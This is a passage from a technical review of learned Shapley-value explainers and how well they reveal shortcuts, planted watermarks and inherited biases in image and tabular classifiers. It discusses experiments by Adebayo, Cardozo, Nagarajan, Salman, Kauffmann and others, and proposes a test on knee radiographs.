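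The comparison is practical on tabular data, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues made it for all eight of their value functions, on datasets with 6 to 54 features. They explained logistic regression models and LightGBM models, which combine many decision trees. The explainers were ordinary feed-forward networks that read the input directly, not side networks. For each value function, they ran KernelSHAP with many samples and measured Recall@1, the share of cases in which the explainer and KernelSHAP ranked the same feature first.

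Besides interventional and observational values, they tested two fixed baselines (zero and the feature's mean) and four other ways to replace a hidden feature. The uniform version draws any value in the feature's range with equal probability. The "joint-marginal" version resembles the interventional one but draws each hidden feature separately. The counterfactual version uses altered inputs that change the prediction, and the filtered version uses real data points whose model output falls in a chosen range.

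| Value function | Recall@1 | Insertion | Deletion | Accuracy of decisions | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Interventional | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
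| Observational | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The last three columns come from the user study below and are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the learned explainers are close enough to the references that differences between the rows reflect the value functions themselves. This is reasonable for the zero baseline, where Recall@1 is 0.90, but hard to accept for the observational and counterfactual versions, where the explainer's top feature differed from the reference's in 37% and 47% of cases, respectively.

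Recall@1 compares each explainer with its own reference, so an explainer can score high without finding shortcuts. For example, a reference with a zero baseline can assign no attribution to a shortcut when the spurious feature is already zero, and an explainer that does the same counts as correct.

The insertion and deletion scores, which here measure how certain the model's predictions are, have the same limitation. Two kinds of Shapley values can get similar scores and still give very different answers about which feature is a shortcut. Interventional and observational values score 0.75 and 0.77 on insertion, and both score 0.16 on deletion. But in the bird example, interventional values give no credit to a feature that the model ignores, while observational values give it 45%.

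### Noise in the reference values

Some disagreement with KernelSHAP is unavoidable because KernelSHAP's own results vary. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and inputs, each time drawing a new sample of 100 data points to fill in hidden features. One of their four datasets was Give Me Some Credit, which contains 45,000 loan records with ten features. For a transformer trained on these records, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons.

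The values changed only slightly, but several features had such similar values that a small change was enough to reorder them. On two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the usual top feature for each input stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs, compared with 70.2% for Give Me Some Credit. Confident predictions could still have unstable rankings.

These figures set a noise floor for tests of learned explainers. On the loan records, even an explainer that always named the usual top feature would match a single KernelSHAP run only about 70% of the time, so a Recall@1 of 0.63 would be close to the best possible result. But Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used more heavily sampled references, which should vary less, and one of their datasets was German Credit, where the top feature was very stable. Noise in the references therefore probably explains only part of the 37% mismatch for observational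 values. The best check would be to compute the references twice and report how often the two runs agree.

Reducing the noise doesn't necessarily make an explanation more accurate. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random sample with a small set of cluster centres that summarise the data. Repeated runs then agreed much more closely. But on the loan records, the top three features differed substantially from those obtained with the full training data in between 78% and 90% of the explanations. The summary had changed the value function in much the same way in every run.

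A learned explainer's weights are fixed after training, so it gives the same explanation for the same input every time, even if that explanation is wrong. An engineer who runs it twice therefore learns nothing about its accuracy. Training several explainers would reveal random errors, but not an error in the surrogate they all learn from.

### What people did with the explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether explanations from their learned explainers helped people make decisions. The 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Each case showed the model's risk score and the details of the applicant, patient or transaction. Some reviews came with no explanation, while the others had a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and a few automatically generated sentences, such as a remark that the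 person's age was high. The value function behind the explanations varied at random, and the participants didn't know which one had been used.

Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The analysis adjusted for dataset, case difficulty and participant experience.

None of the eight value functions reliably made decisions more accurate. The highest odds ratio was 1.19, for joint-marginal explanations, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people are right 70% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to being right 65% to 80% of the time with one. The study is good evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

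Confidence rose more clearly. The odds ratios for strong confidence were 1.58 with observational explanations, 1.55 with counterfactual ones, and 1.49 with those that used a mean baseline. If half of all decisions would otherwise have carried strong confidence, a ratio of 1.58 would raise the share to 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

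The two value functions that increased participants' confidence most were also the two whose explainers most often disagreed with their references about the top feature. This may be a coincidence, since there were only eight value functions. But participants had no way to notice that the top feature was wrong, so their confidence can't replace checking the explainer.

Participants found the joint-marginal explanations clearest and often found the zero-baseline and filtered ones confusing, although those two had the highest Recall@1. None of the benchmark measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on fewer features were even associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use. These results are a good reason to test explanations on people, but they don't discredit the measures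 as tests of faithfulness, because an accurate explanation of a strange model may well be confusing.

The larger the model's error, the less likely participants were to decide correctly (odds ratio 0.19). This is the most relevant finding for shortcuts, because they do most of their damage when the model is wrong. A useful explanation would help people overrule the model in those cases. The published estimates average the effect of explanations over all cases, so harm elsewhere could cancel out a benefit on the model's mistakes.

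The task also made shortcuts hard to notice. Participants saw only four features, so a spurious feature ranked fifth would not appear, and they judged one case at a time. An engineer auditing a model would look for a suspicious feature that recurs across many cases. The task in a blinded study of shortcut detection by Adebayo and colleagues is closer to this kind of audit.

### Flagging unreliable explanations

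An engineer could use a learned explainer for most inputs and use extra computation only where it is likely to fail. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their method for doing this on language models and tabular classifiers, correcting 0%, 20%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the inputs. The method was good at identifying inputs with poor explanations, and the corrections improved the worst explanations. Combining the learned explanation with a sampled one also gave better results than using either alone.

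For a biased model, the benefit depends on which inputs the method flags. Suppose the engineer can correct 20% of her images and 5% are conflict cases. If the method flags conflict cases perfectly, she can correct all of them with a quarter of her corrections. If the flags are unrelated to the spurious feature, she corrects only one in five conflict cases, and the rest keep their misleading explanations. The overall average could improve either way.

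The correction also depends on which model the new samples come from. With AutoGnothi, sampling more coalitions from the surrogate would bring the explanation closer to the surrogate's Shapley values but would not correct the surrogate's errors. Sampling from the backbone would avoid this problem but would require many runs for each flagged image.

To measure how much the method helps on conflict cases, the engineer could compare explanation errors on those cases with errors on the rest, before and after correction. She would need to know which feature the model wrongly relies on and which images contain it. The tests of AutoGnothi on Imagenette, MURA, Pets and Yelp don't include that information.

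## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the model

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a model so that they have a known answer to compare an explanation with. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model on those images, and train a second model on images where the mark is absent or carries no information. They know which images contain the mark and where it is, and they can add it to any test image and measure how much each model's output changes. A faithful explanation should give the mark a lot of credit for the first model and little for the second.

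### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues established the design for this kind of experiment in 2022. They used hand radiographs sorted into five age groups, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted signals were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand radiograph from the pre-puberty group and trained a new network on the altered dataset.

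They computed a spurious score for each network by taking images that lacked the signal and that the network didn't assign to the marked class, adding the signal, and counting how often the network switched to that class. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score only counts changes in the predicted class, so a normal network can still respond to the signal. For example, a tag that raised the probability of pre-puberty from 0.05 to 0.30 in every image might never change the prediction, but a faithful explanation should give the tag some credit.

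All four attribution methods in the experiment were gradient methods, which calculate a pixel's importance from how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. None of them estimates Shapley values by hiding features. The results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate FastSHAP or AutoGnothi would be, but the experiment's design would work for them too.

To compare two explanation maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used it in three measures:

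- Known signal detection compares a spurious network's map of a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares a spurious network's map of an unmarked image with a normal network's map. A high score is bad, because someone who has only unmarked images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of a marked image. A high score is bad, because the map looks much the same whether or not the network uses the mark. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

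The table gives the results for the tag. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive parts of the gradient, has its own rows because its scores differ from those of the other methods.

| Dataset and methods | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal network against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, three methods | 0.65–0.67 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
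| Knees, three methods | 0.47–0.51 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.41–0.48 |
| Knees, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, three methods | 0.71–0.79 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The methods usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they often highlighted it when the network didn't. On dog photos, the plain gradient method's maps were closer to the ideal tag-only map for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious network (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted on such a photo would learn almost nothing about whether the network used it.

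Blur was harder to detect, with known signal detection scores of only 0.13 to 0.35. This result is less certain than it looks, because an appendix table that appears to report the same comparison for blurred hand radiographs gives 0.49 to 0.92.

The ideal map is also a poor target for Shapley values. It gives all the credit to the tag, but a network can depend heavily on a tag and still use the bones. In the knee example, the correct values are 0.65 for the tag and 0.15 for the joint, so a comparison with the ideal map would penalise an explainer for correctly giving the joint 0.15.

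#### Reading the cause-for-concern scores

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal a tag when the user doesn't know about it and sees only untagged images. This is hard to accept for three of the four methods on their own similarity scale. For those three, the maps of hand radiographs from spurious and normal networks had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, clearly fits the conclusion.

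But weak similarity doesn't show that the methods work either, because two normal networks trained from different random weights may also produce different maps. If their maps had a similarity of 0.37, a score of 0.37 between a spurious and a normal network would have nothing to do with the tag. The researchers trained five networks of each kind and could have made this comparison, but the published tables don't include it. Without it, the cause-for-concern scores don't support a conclusion either way.

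#### What 200 people concluded

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, TCAV, which measures how strongly a class responds to a concept the user chooses, or a ranking of the most influential training images. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

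| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the other explanations don't work in practice. A milder reading is possible, because participants who had no warning rated the spurious network 3 with an explanation and 4 without one. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they still rated the normal network 4, so these explanations made them more doubtful of the spurious network in particular. But a 3 is only the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well deploy a network that nobody objects to.

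With SmoothGrad, warning participants about possible spurious signals changed neither median rating. The normal network stayed at 4 and the spurious network at 3, so the warning didn't lead participants to reject the spurious network.

### A classifier in place of the engineer

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations contain information about a shortcut even if people can't see it. They trained a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a clean network. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer's score, and 0.5 is chance.

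For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks from different random weights. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. Testing on new networks provides much of what the cause-for-concern scores lacked, because the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising quirks of particular networks, including differences that come only from random initial weights.

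The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated shapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise. With integrated gradients, a method that Adebayo and colleagues had also tested, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on dSprites and at least 0.98 on 3dshapes. For images that lacked the signal and came from an unmarked class, its accuracy was just as high on 3dshapes and was between 0.59 and 0.69 on dSprites. People could not see any sign of the shortcut in these maps.

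The experiment also casts doubt on SSIM as a measure of similarity. Spurious and clean networks trained on 3dshapes with the square had a cause-for-concern score of 0.83, which is high similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' scale, yet the classifier told them apart every time. When Cardozo and colleagues replaced the explanations with pure noise, the classifier's performance fell to 0.51, but the SSIM scores stayed above 0.96. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found almost no similarity between random images. The results probably differ because SSIM gives two faint patterns a high score, so the score depends on the scaling of the maps.

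The classifier had a large advantage over an engineer, who has only one network and doesn't know what she is looking for. It was trained on thousands of labelled explanations, all from networks with the same planted signal. The result therefore shows that the explanations contain the information, but it doesn't show that an engineer could use it.

A high score also doesn't mean that the explanations are faithful. An explainer that highlighted the joint whenever the network used the tag, and the tag whenever it used the joint, would be wrong every time, but a classifier could still separate the two kinds of network perfectly from its explanations.

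### Explanations that follow whatever stands out

The false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment suggest that an attribution method may respond more to how a tag looks than to its role in the network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. One training set had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second had it on half of each, and a third had no watermarks.

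Networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on images with the same bias and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A good explanation method should therefore give the watermark more credit in these networks than in the others.

The researchers tested five methods, including Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values and the closest of the five to the explainers discussed here. The importance these methods gave the watermarked area barely reflected the watermark's role in training, which accounted for at most 3% of the variation. Whether a test image contained the watermark accounted for more than 45%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp boundaries in an image without using the network. The methods also gave the watermark much less importance when the researchers recoded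 the images so that bright areas had small values instead of large ones.

Some of that importance may be genuine. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on plain images and 0.85 when most dogs and a few cats carried a watermark, so the watermark affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues want an explanation to highlight features that carry information about the label, but a faithful Shapley explanation credits any feature that changes the output, including one that only makes predictions less accurate.

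This defence is weaker for the networks trained with the watermark on half of each class. Their AUC was 0.89 both with and without watermarks, which suggests they had learned to ignore it. However, the maps show absolute values, so if one part of the watermark raises the output by 0.3 and the part next to it lowers it by 0.3, both look important even though the whole watermark has no effect. FastSHAP, ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi produce positive and negative values, so an engineer can add them up over the whole watermark before deciding whether the network relies on it.

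### A marker that helps and then harms

A planted feature can raise a class's score in one context and lower it in another. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) call a feature a contextual distractor if adding it to an otherwise complete image lowers the score of the class being explained. They trained networks to recognise dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog, 30% of the cats and no birds. They then explained the "cat" score for cats that carried the marker.

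The researchers divided each image into 64 patches and hid patches by replacing them with a fixed colour. The score was the logit, the network's raw output for a class before it is converted into a probability. In a vision transformer, adding the marker raised the cat logit by an average of 0.92 when the visible patches gave little evidence of a cat, but lowered it by 1.33 when they gave strong evidence.

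A marker linked to dogs can also raise the score for cats, possibly because it never appears on birds and so makes both cats and dogs more likely. The logits of several classes can also rise together. If the marker raises the cat logit by 1 and the dog logit by 3, the probability of "dog" rises relative to "cat", but the marker still appears to help "cat".

#### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues compared Shapley values with the least core, another way to divide the same total. The least core assigns credits so that the largest shortfall of any coalition is as small as possible, where a shortfall is the amount by which the members' total credit falls below the coalition's own score.

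*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with six features. Four useful features add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the score, and two distractors add 5 each. A bonus of 60 applies only when all four useful features are visible and both distractors are hidden. The complete input therefore scores 40 + 10 = 50, while the four useful features alone score 100.

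The Shapley value of each distractor is 3. All four useful features come before both distractors in one out of 15 orderings, and adding the first distractor then removes the bonus of 60. The average loss is 60/15 = 4, or 2 for each distractor, which leaves 5 − 2 = 3.

For the least core, let x be the combined credit of the two distractors. The useful features then share 50 − x, and two coalitions determine the answer:

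Shortfall of the four useful features: 100 − (50 − x) = 50 + x

Shortfall of the two distractors: 10 − x

The larger of these is smallest at x = −20, where both are 30. The least core gives the pair −20, and the Shapley values give it +6. Adding the pair to the four useful features lowers the score by 50, but neither method gives the pair −50.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The credit that the least core gives to a distractor can't exceed the distractor's effect on the complete image plus the largest shortfall. In this example, that limit is −50 + 30 = −20. Shapley values have no such limit because they average the distractor's effect on the complete image with its effects in all the smaller contexts.

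One problem with the least core is that it often allows many solutions. In the six-feature example, one standard solver gave the distractors 5 and −25, while two rules for choosing among the solutions gave each of them −10. Kera and colleagues also found that sampling coalitions instead of using all of them can make harmful features harder to identify. Nagarajan and colleagues had to use samples in their experiments, with 6,400 of the 2^64 coalitions in the marker experiment, so their least-core values may be inaccurate.

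#### What the comparison found

They also looked for distractors in ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to a context that already showed much of the stove lowered the "stove" logit by 1.19 (from 9.00 to 7.80, rounded). The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, and its least-core value was 0.85. In a picture of a flagpole, adding the American flag to a strong context lowered the logit by 2.82, but the flag's Shapley value was 3.76 and its least-core value was 1.77.

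The table gives the averages. The marker rows show the credit per patch, and the other rows show the total credit for a region.

| Network and region | Shapley | Least core |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, red marker | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Vision transformer, red marker | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| ResNet-50, selected regions in photographs | 2.338 | 1.262 |
| Vision transformer, selected regions in photographs | 2.177 | 1.645 |
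| ResNet-50, random regions | 0.614 | 0.838 |
| Vision transformer, random regions | 1.810 | 1.959 |

Nagarajan and colleagues say the Shapley values give distractors too much credit, but whether they do depends on what the engineer wants to know. The fire can have a value of 3.60 and still lower the logit by 1.19 in one strong context, because it must raise the logit considerably in many weaker ones. An engineer looking for shortcuts should want to know that the network treats fire as strong evidence of a stove when little else is visible, since it might do the same with a photograph of a campfire. To find out whether the fire hurts the prediction in the complete image, she can hide it and run the network again, which takes much less computation than the least core.

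A learned explainer that gave the fire 3.60 would also have no explainer error, because 3.60 is the fire's Shapley value. If that value misleads someone, the cause is the choice to use Shapley values, and a better side network wouldn't help.

#### Selecting regions by sign reversal

The researchers selected images and regions partly because they showed the pattern they wanted to study. For each network, they kept 100 images of cats with markers in which the marker raised the logit in the weakest fifth of sampled contexts and lowered it in the strongest fifth. In the photographs, they started with regions that most human annotators considered separate from the main object, then kept those that helped in weak contexts and harmed in strong ones. This left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for the vision transformer.

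The researchers' theorem predicts a gap between Shapley values and the least core when a feature's effect falls far enough from weak contexts to strong ones. They chose regions with such a fall, so a gap was likely from the start. The experiment fairly tests whether the predicted gap appears in real networks, but it can't show how often ordinary images contain such regions. The random regions can't show this either, because the researchers removed any that had the same reversal. They acknowledge that their results describe the selected regions rather than ImageNet as a whole.

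Chance could produce some of the reversals. Hiding patches makes a network's output fluctuate, and "strong" contexts are those where the logit happens to be high. If adding a region replaces one random fluctuation with another, high logits will tend to fall and low ones to rise, even though the region has no effect on average. This could make a generally helpful region look harmful in strong contexts, though it wouldn't explain the large Shapley values. The share of random regions that showed a reversal would indicate how much of the pattern is due to chance.

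A further experiment on the same selected images supports the idea that averaging over weak contexts causes the gap. Nagarajan and colleagues replaced Shapley values with averages over contexts in which each other patch appears with a fixed probability, and they varied that probability. For ResNet-50, the marker received 0.457 more credit than in the least core when the probability was 20%, and 0.145 less when it was 80%.

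### Tracing a shortcut to the training images

The experiments so far mostly explain test images in which the planted feature is visible, but a shortcut can also cause a mistake when it is absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the corner of the sheep images in a training set of sheep and cows. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting important regions, pointed mainly to the sheep.

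Their alternative highlights parts of the training images. To find training images that influenced the prediction, it checks whether a small change to the network's weights that improves its output for a training image would also improve its output for the test image. It then calculates which pixels of the training image this influence depends on. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image showed a sheep with a red square, and the method highlighted the square.

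Bacha and George tested their maps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They kept the 20% of a training image's pixels that scored highest on the map, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. The error on the related test image fell by 0.078. When they kept a random 20% instead, the error rose by 0.083. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the difference was too large to be chance, so the maps find pixels that matter in training. The evidence on shortcuts is weaker because it comes from one artificial square. The method also requires the training images, which an engineer with only the finished network may not have.

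They consider Grad-CAM's failure unavoidable, because a method that analyses only the test image can't highlight a square that isn't there. Shapley values can partly avoid this problem by assigning a value to the empty corner. Suppose a network outputs 1 for "sheep" if the square is present and 0 otherwise, and half of the images have the square. For an image without the square, hiding the corner gives an average output of 0.5 under interventional values, and revealing it lowers the output to 0. The corner's Shapley value is therefore −0.5, so an engineer would see that an empty patch of grass counted heavily against "sheep". If hiding the corner means replacing it with a plain patch, the output stays at 0 and the corner's Shapley value is 0.

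This case would be difficult for a learned explainer. If it were trained on the same biased images, every sheep in its training data would have the square, and it would have to estimate the corner's value from cows alone.

### A test that would isolate explainer error

A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no experiment that ran FastSHAP, ViT Shapley or AutoGnothi on a model with a planted shortcut. The closest work measures how accurate learned explainers are on ordinary models. Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with reference Shapley values on tabular data. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) compared a learned explainer for language models with precomputed Shapley values. It used both squared error and rank correlation, because an explainer can get the sizes of the values roughly right but their order wrong. When the explainer had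 little training data, its rank correlation with the reference values was only 0.42 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

A direct test could combine these comparisons with a planted tag, using two vision transformer backbones trained on knee radiographs. The tag would appear on 95% of arthritic knees and 5% of healthy ones in the shortcut backbone's training data, and on half of each group in the clean backbone's. We could use the spurious score to check that only the shortcut backbone relies heavily on the tag. It would also help to measure the average change in probability when the tag is added, because the spurious score misses effects too small to change the prediction.

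#### One value function for every method

All the explanations have to use the same coalition scores, or differences between them could come from the value function. The simplest solution is to train both backbones on randomly masked images, so that they can score coalitions without a surrogate. A coalition's score is then the probability of arthritis that the backbone predicts when only the coalition's patches are visible. Covert and colleagues tested ViT Shapley on a classifier trained this way.

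Three methods would explain these scores: a side network like AutoGnothi's, a separate explainer like ViT Shapley's, and direct sampling of coalitions, which provides the reference values. Both learned explainers should train with the same loss, images and coalitions. With 196 patches, the reference values will contain some noise because SHAP's results vary between runs, so the sampling should run twice to measure that noise. A smaller version with 16 patches would have 65,536 coalitions, few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

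Each explainer should also be trained twice for each backbone, once on the biased images and once on the balanced ones. Otherwise the shortcut backbone would always be paired with explainers trained on biased data, and the effects of the backbone and the training data could not be separated. The clean backbone with an explainer trained on biased images is the most informative combination, because any reliance on the tag would then come from the explainer.

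#### Comparing errors with the cue present, absent and in conflict

Each test image would appear once with the tag and once without it. Tagged arthritic knees and untagged healthy knees fit the pattern in the biased data, where the tag goes with arthritis. The difference between clean and shortcut models is easiest to see in the conflict cases, which are tagged healthy knees and untagged arthritic knees.

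The error for each image is the explainer's total credit for the tag's patches minus the reference total. Keeping the sign lets random errors cancel out in the average. The same calculation for the joint's patches would show where any missing credit went. The results below are invented, and are for tagged healthy knees with explainers trained on biased images.

| Backbone | Reference value of the tag | Side network | Separate explainer |
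|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

With the shortcut backbone, both explainers correctly show the backbone's bias. With the clean backbone, the side network overstates the tag's contribution by 0.20 and the separate explainer by 0.05. If the side network's error were only 0.01 on tagged arthritic knees, the error would occur mostly in conflict cases. If its error on the healthy knees fell to 0.04 after training on balanced images, the biased training data would be the main cause.

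An error of 0.20 on one image could easily be due to chance. If the errors vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 400 images has a standard error of 0.01, which is small enough to detect a shift of 0.05. But all 400 explanations come from the same trained explainer, so chance variation in its training could affect them all. Each explainer therefore has to be trained several times from different random weights, as Cardozo and colleagues did with their networks.

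#### Adding AutoGnothi's other components

The first version leaves out the surrogate, which may be a large source of error in AutoGnothi. A second version would train the surrogate in the usual way and compute reference values from both the surrogate and the backbone. The error from training the explainer is then the gap between the side network's estimates and the surrogate's reference values, while the gap between the two sets of reference values is the error the surrogate adds.

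The second version could also test whether training on the true labels affects the explanations. Researchers could train one side network with the label-training stage from *Gnothi Seauton* and one without it. Both would be trained on biased images to explain the clean backbone. If only the network trained on labels gives the tag too much credit, the training recipe is at fault.

The side network's input needs a separate check, because a backbone can encode the tag clearly in its activations without using it for the prediction. Clark and colleagues' three training sets suggest a way to vary how clearly the tag is encoded. A backbone trained with the tag equally common in both classes may have learned to detect and ignore it, while one trained without the tag may hardly encode it at all. A simple classifier trained to detect the tag from each backbone's activations would measure the difference.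 If the side network's errors grow as the tag becomes easier to detect, and the separate explainer's errors don't, the side network is probably using the tag as a cue.

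## Biases found in real pretrained models

The engineer's knee network probably wasn't trained from scratch. Medical datasets are small, so developers often adapt a network pretrained on a large general collection of images, a practice called transfer learning. The knee network could therefore rely on a shortcut that doesn't appear in the knee radiographs.

### Shortcuts that survive transfer

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, pretrained networks on the modified dataset, and adapted them to other tasks whose training images never contained the square. They then measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified image made the network misclassify it. Because the square could also cause errors by covering something important, they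 compared these networks with others pretrained on ordinary ImageNet.

The square caused more mistakes in the networks that had seen it during pretraining, whether the researchers retrained only the final layer or the whole network. The effect was smaller when they retrained the whole network. Marking more of the dogs made the original networks more sensitive to the square but had no clear effect on the retrained ones.

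A shortcut can survive retraining. Suppose a pretrained linear classifier computes the score 2 × joint + 3 × tag. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature. If no knee in the new dataset has a tag, the tag feature is always 0, so its weight stays at 3 however long training lasts. Any tagged knee the classifier scores after deployment then gets 3 added to its score.

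To remove the bias, Salman and colleagues put the square on images of every class in the new dataset, so that it carried no information about the label. This worked when they retrained the whole network, but didn't fully remove the bias when they kept the earlier layers frozen. In that case, the new final layer can only reweight the features it receives, and the square may already be mixed into the useful ones.

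More natural features also transferred. Some networks were pretrained on photographs where dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. They were still sensitive to people after retraining on photographs without people. Other networks were pretrained on faces where most old people were men and most young people were women. These networks still associated men with old age after the researchers retrained the final layer on a balanced set.

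Even pretraining on unmodified ImageNet passed on biases. A yellow circle pushes an ImageNet network towards predicting "tennis ball", and the circle still skewed predictions after the network was adapted to CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball class. It didn't have this effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

An inherited shortcut is especially difficult for a learned explainer. AutoGnothi trains its surrogate and explainer on data from the new task. If that data contains no tags, training never corrects how either network responds to one, for the same reason the linear classifier's weight stayed at 3. On the first knee image with a tag, the backbone's output could jump while the explainer attributes the output to the joint. Running the backbone on that image with the tag hidden and then visible would still reveal the jump.

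### Pretraining without labels

Many backbones learn without task labels. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn similar representations for different crops of the same photograph. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such networks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language, and researchers use the name for models that are right for the wrong reasons.

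These networks don't predict a class, so the researchers explained why a network represents two images as similar. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that produced it. An extension called BiLRP does this for both images and combines the results:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP( Φₖ(x) ) ⊗ LRP( Φₖ(x′) )

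Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the network's representation of image x. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every value in one image's map by every value in the other's. This gives each pair of patches a value, which can show, for example, that two images count as similar because both contain writing.

The researchers found that in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions, the similarity between radiographs of COVID-19 patients came from written annotations. They then trained a COVID-19 classifier on its representations, using radiographs from the NIH and from a public collection on GitHub. The classifier's accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it misdiagnosed 40% of the COVID-negative cases. The test set had only 25 of these cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. But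 the classifier made no mistakes on the 45 NIH images, so it clearly did worse on the GitHub ones.

They also built classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the photograph and that all three networks matched fish photographs by the people in them. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent on the original images, on truck images that all have a logo added, and on fish photographs that all contain people.

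| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP, text features removed | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck results are more convincing than the fish results. Adding a logo hurt only CLIP, as BiLRP had suggested, and removing the internal features that responded most to text almost eliminated the drop. The fish results are less clear because photographs with people in them may be harder for any model. The network trained with labels also lost 2 points on them, although Barlow Twins lost 7.5.

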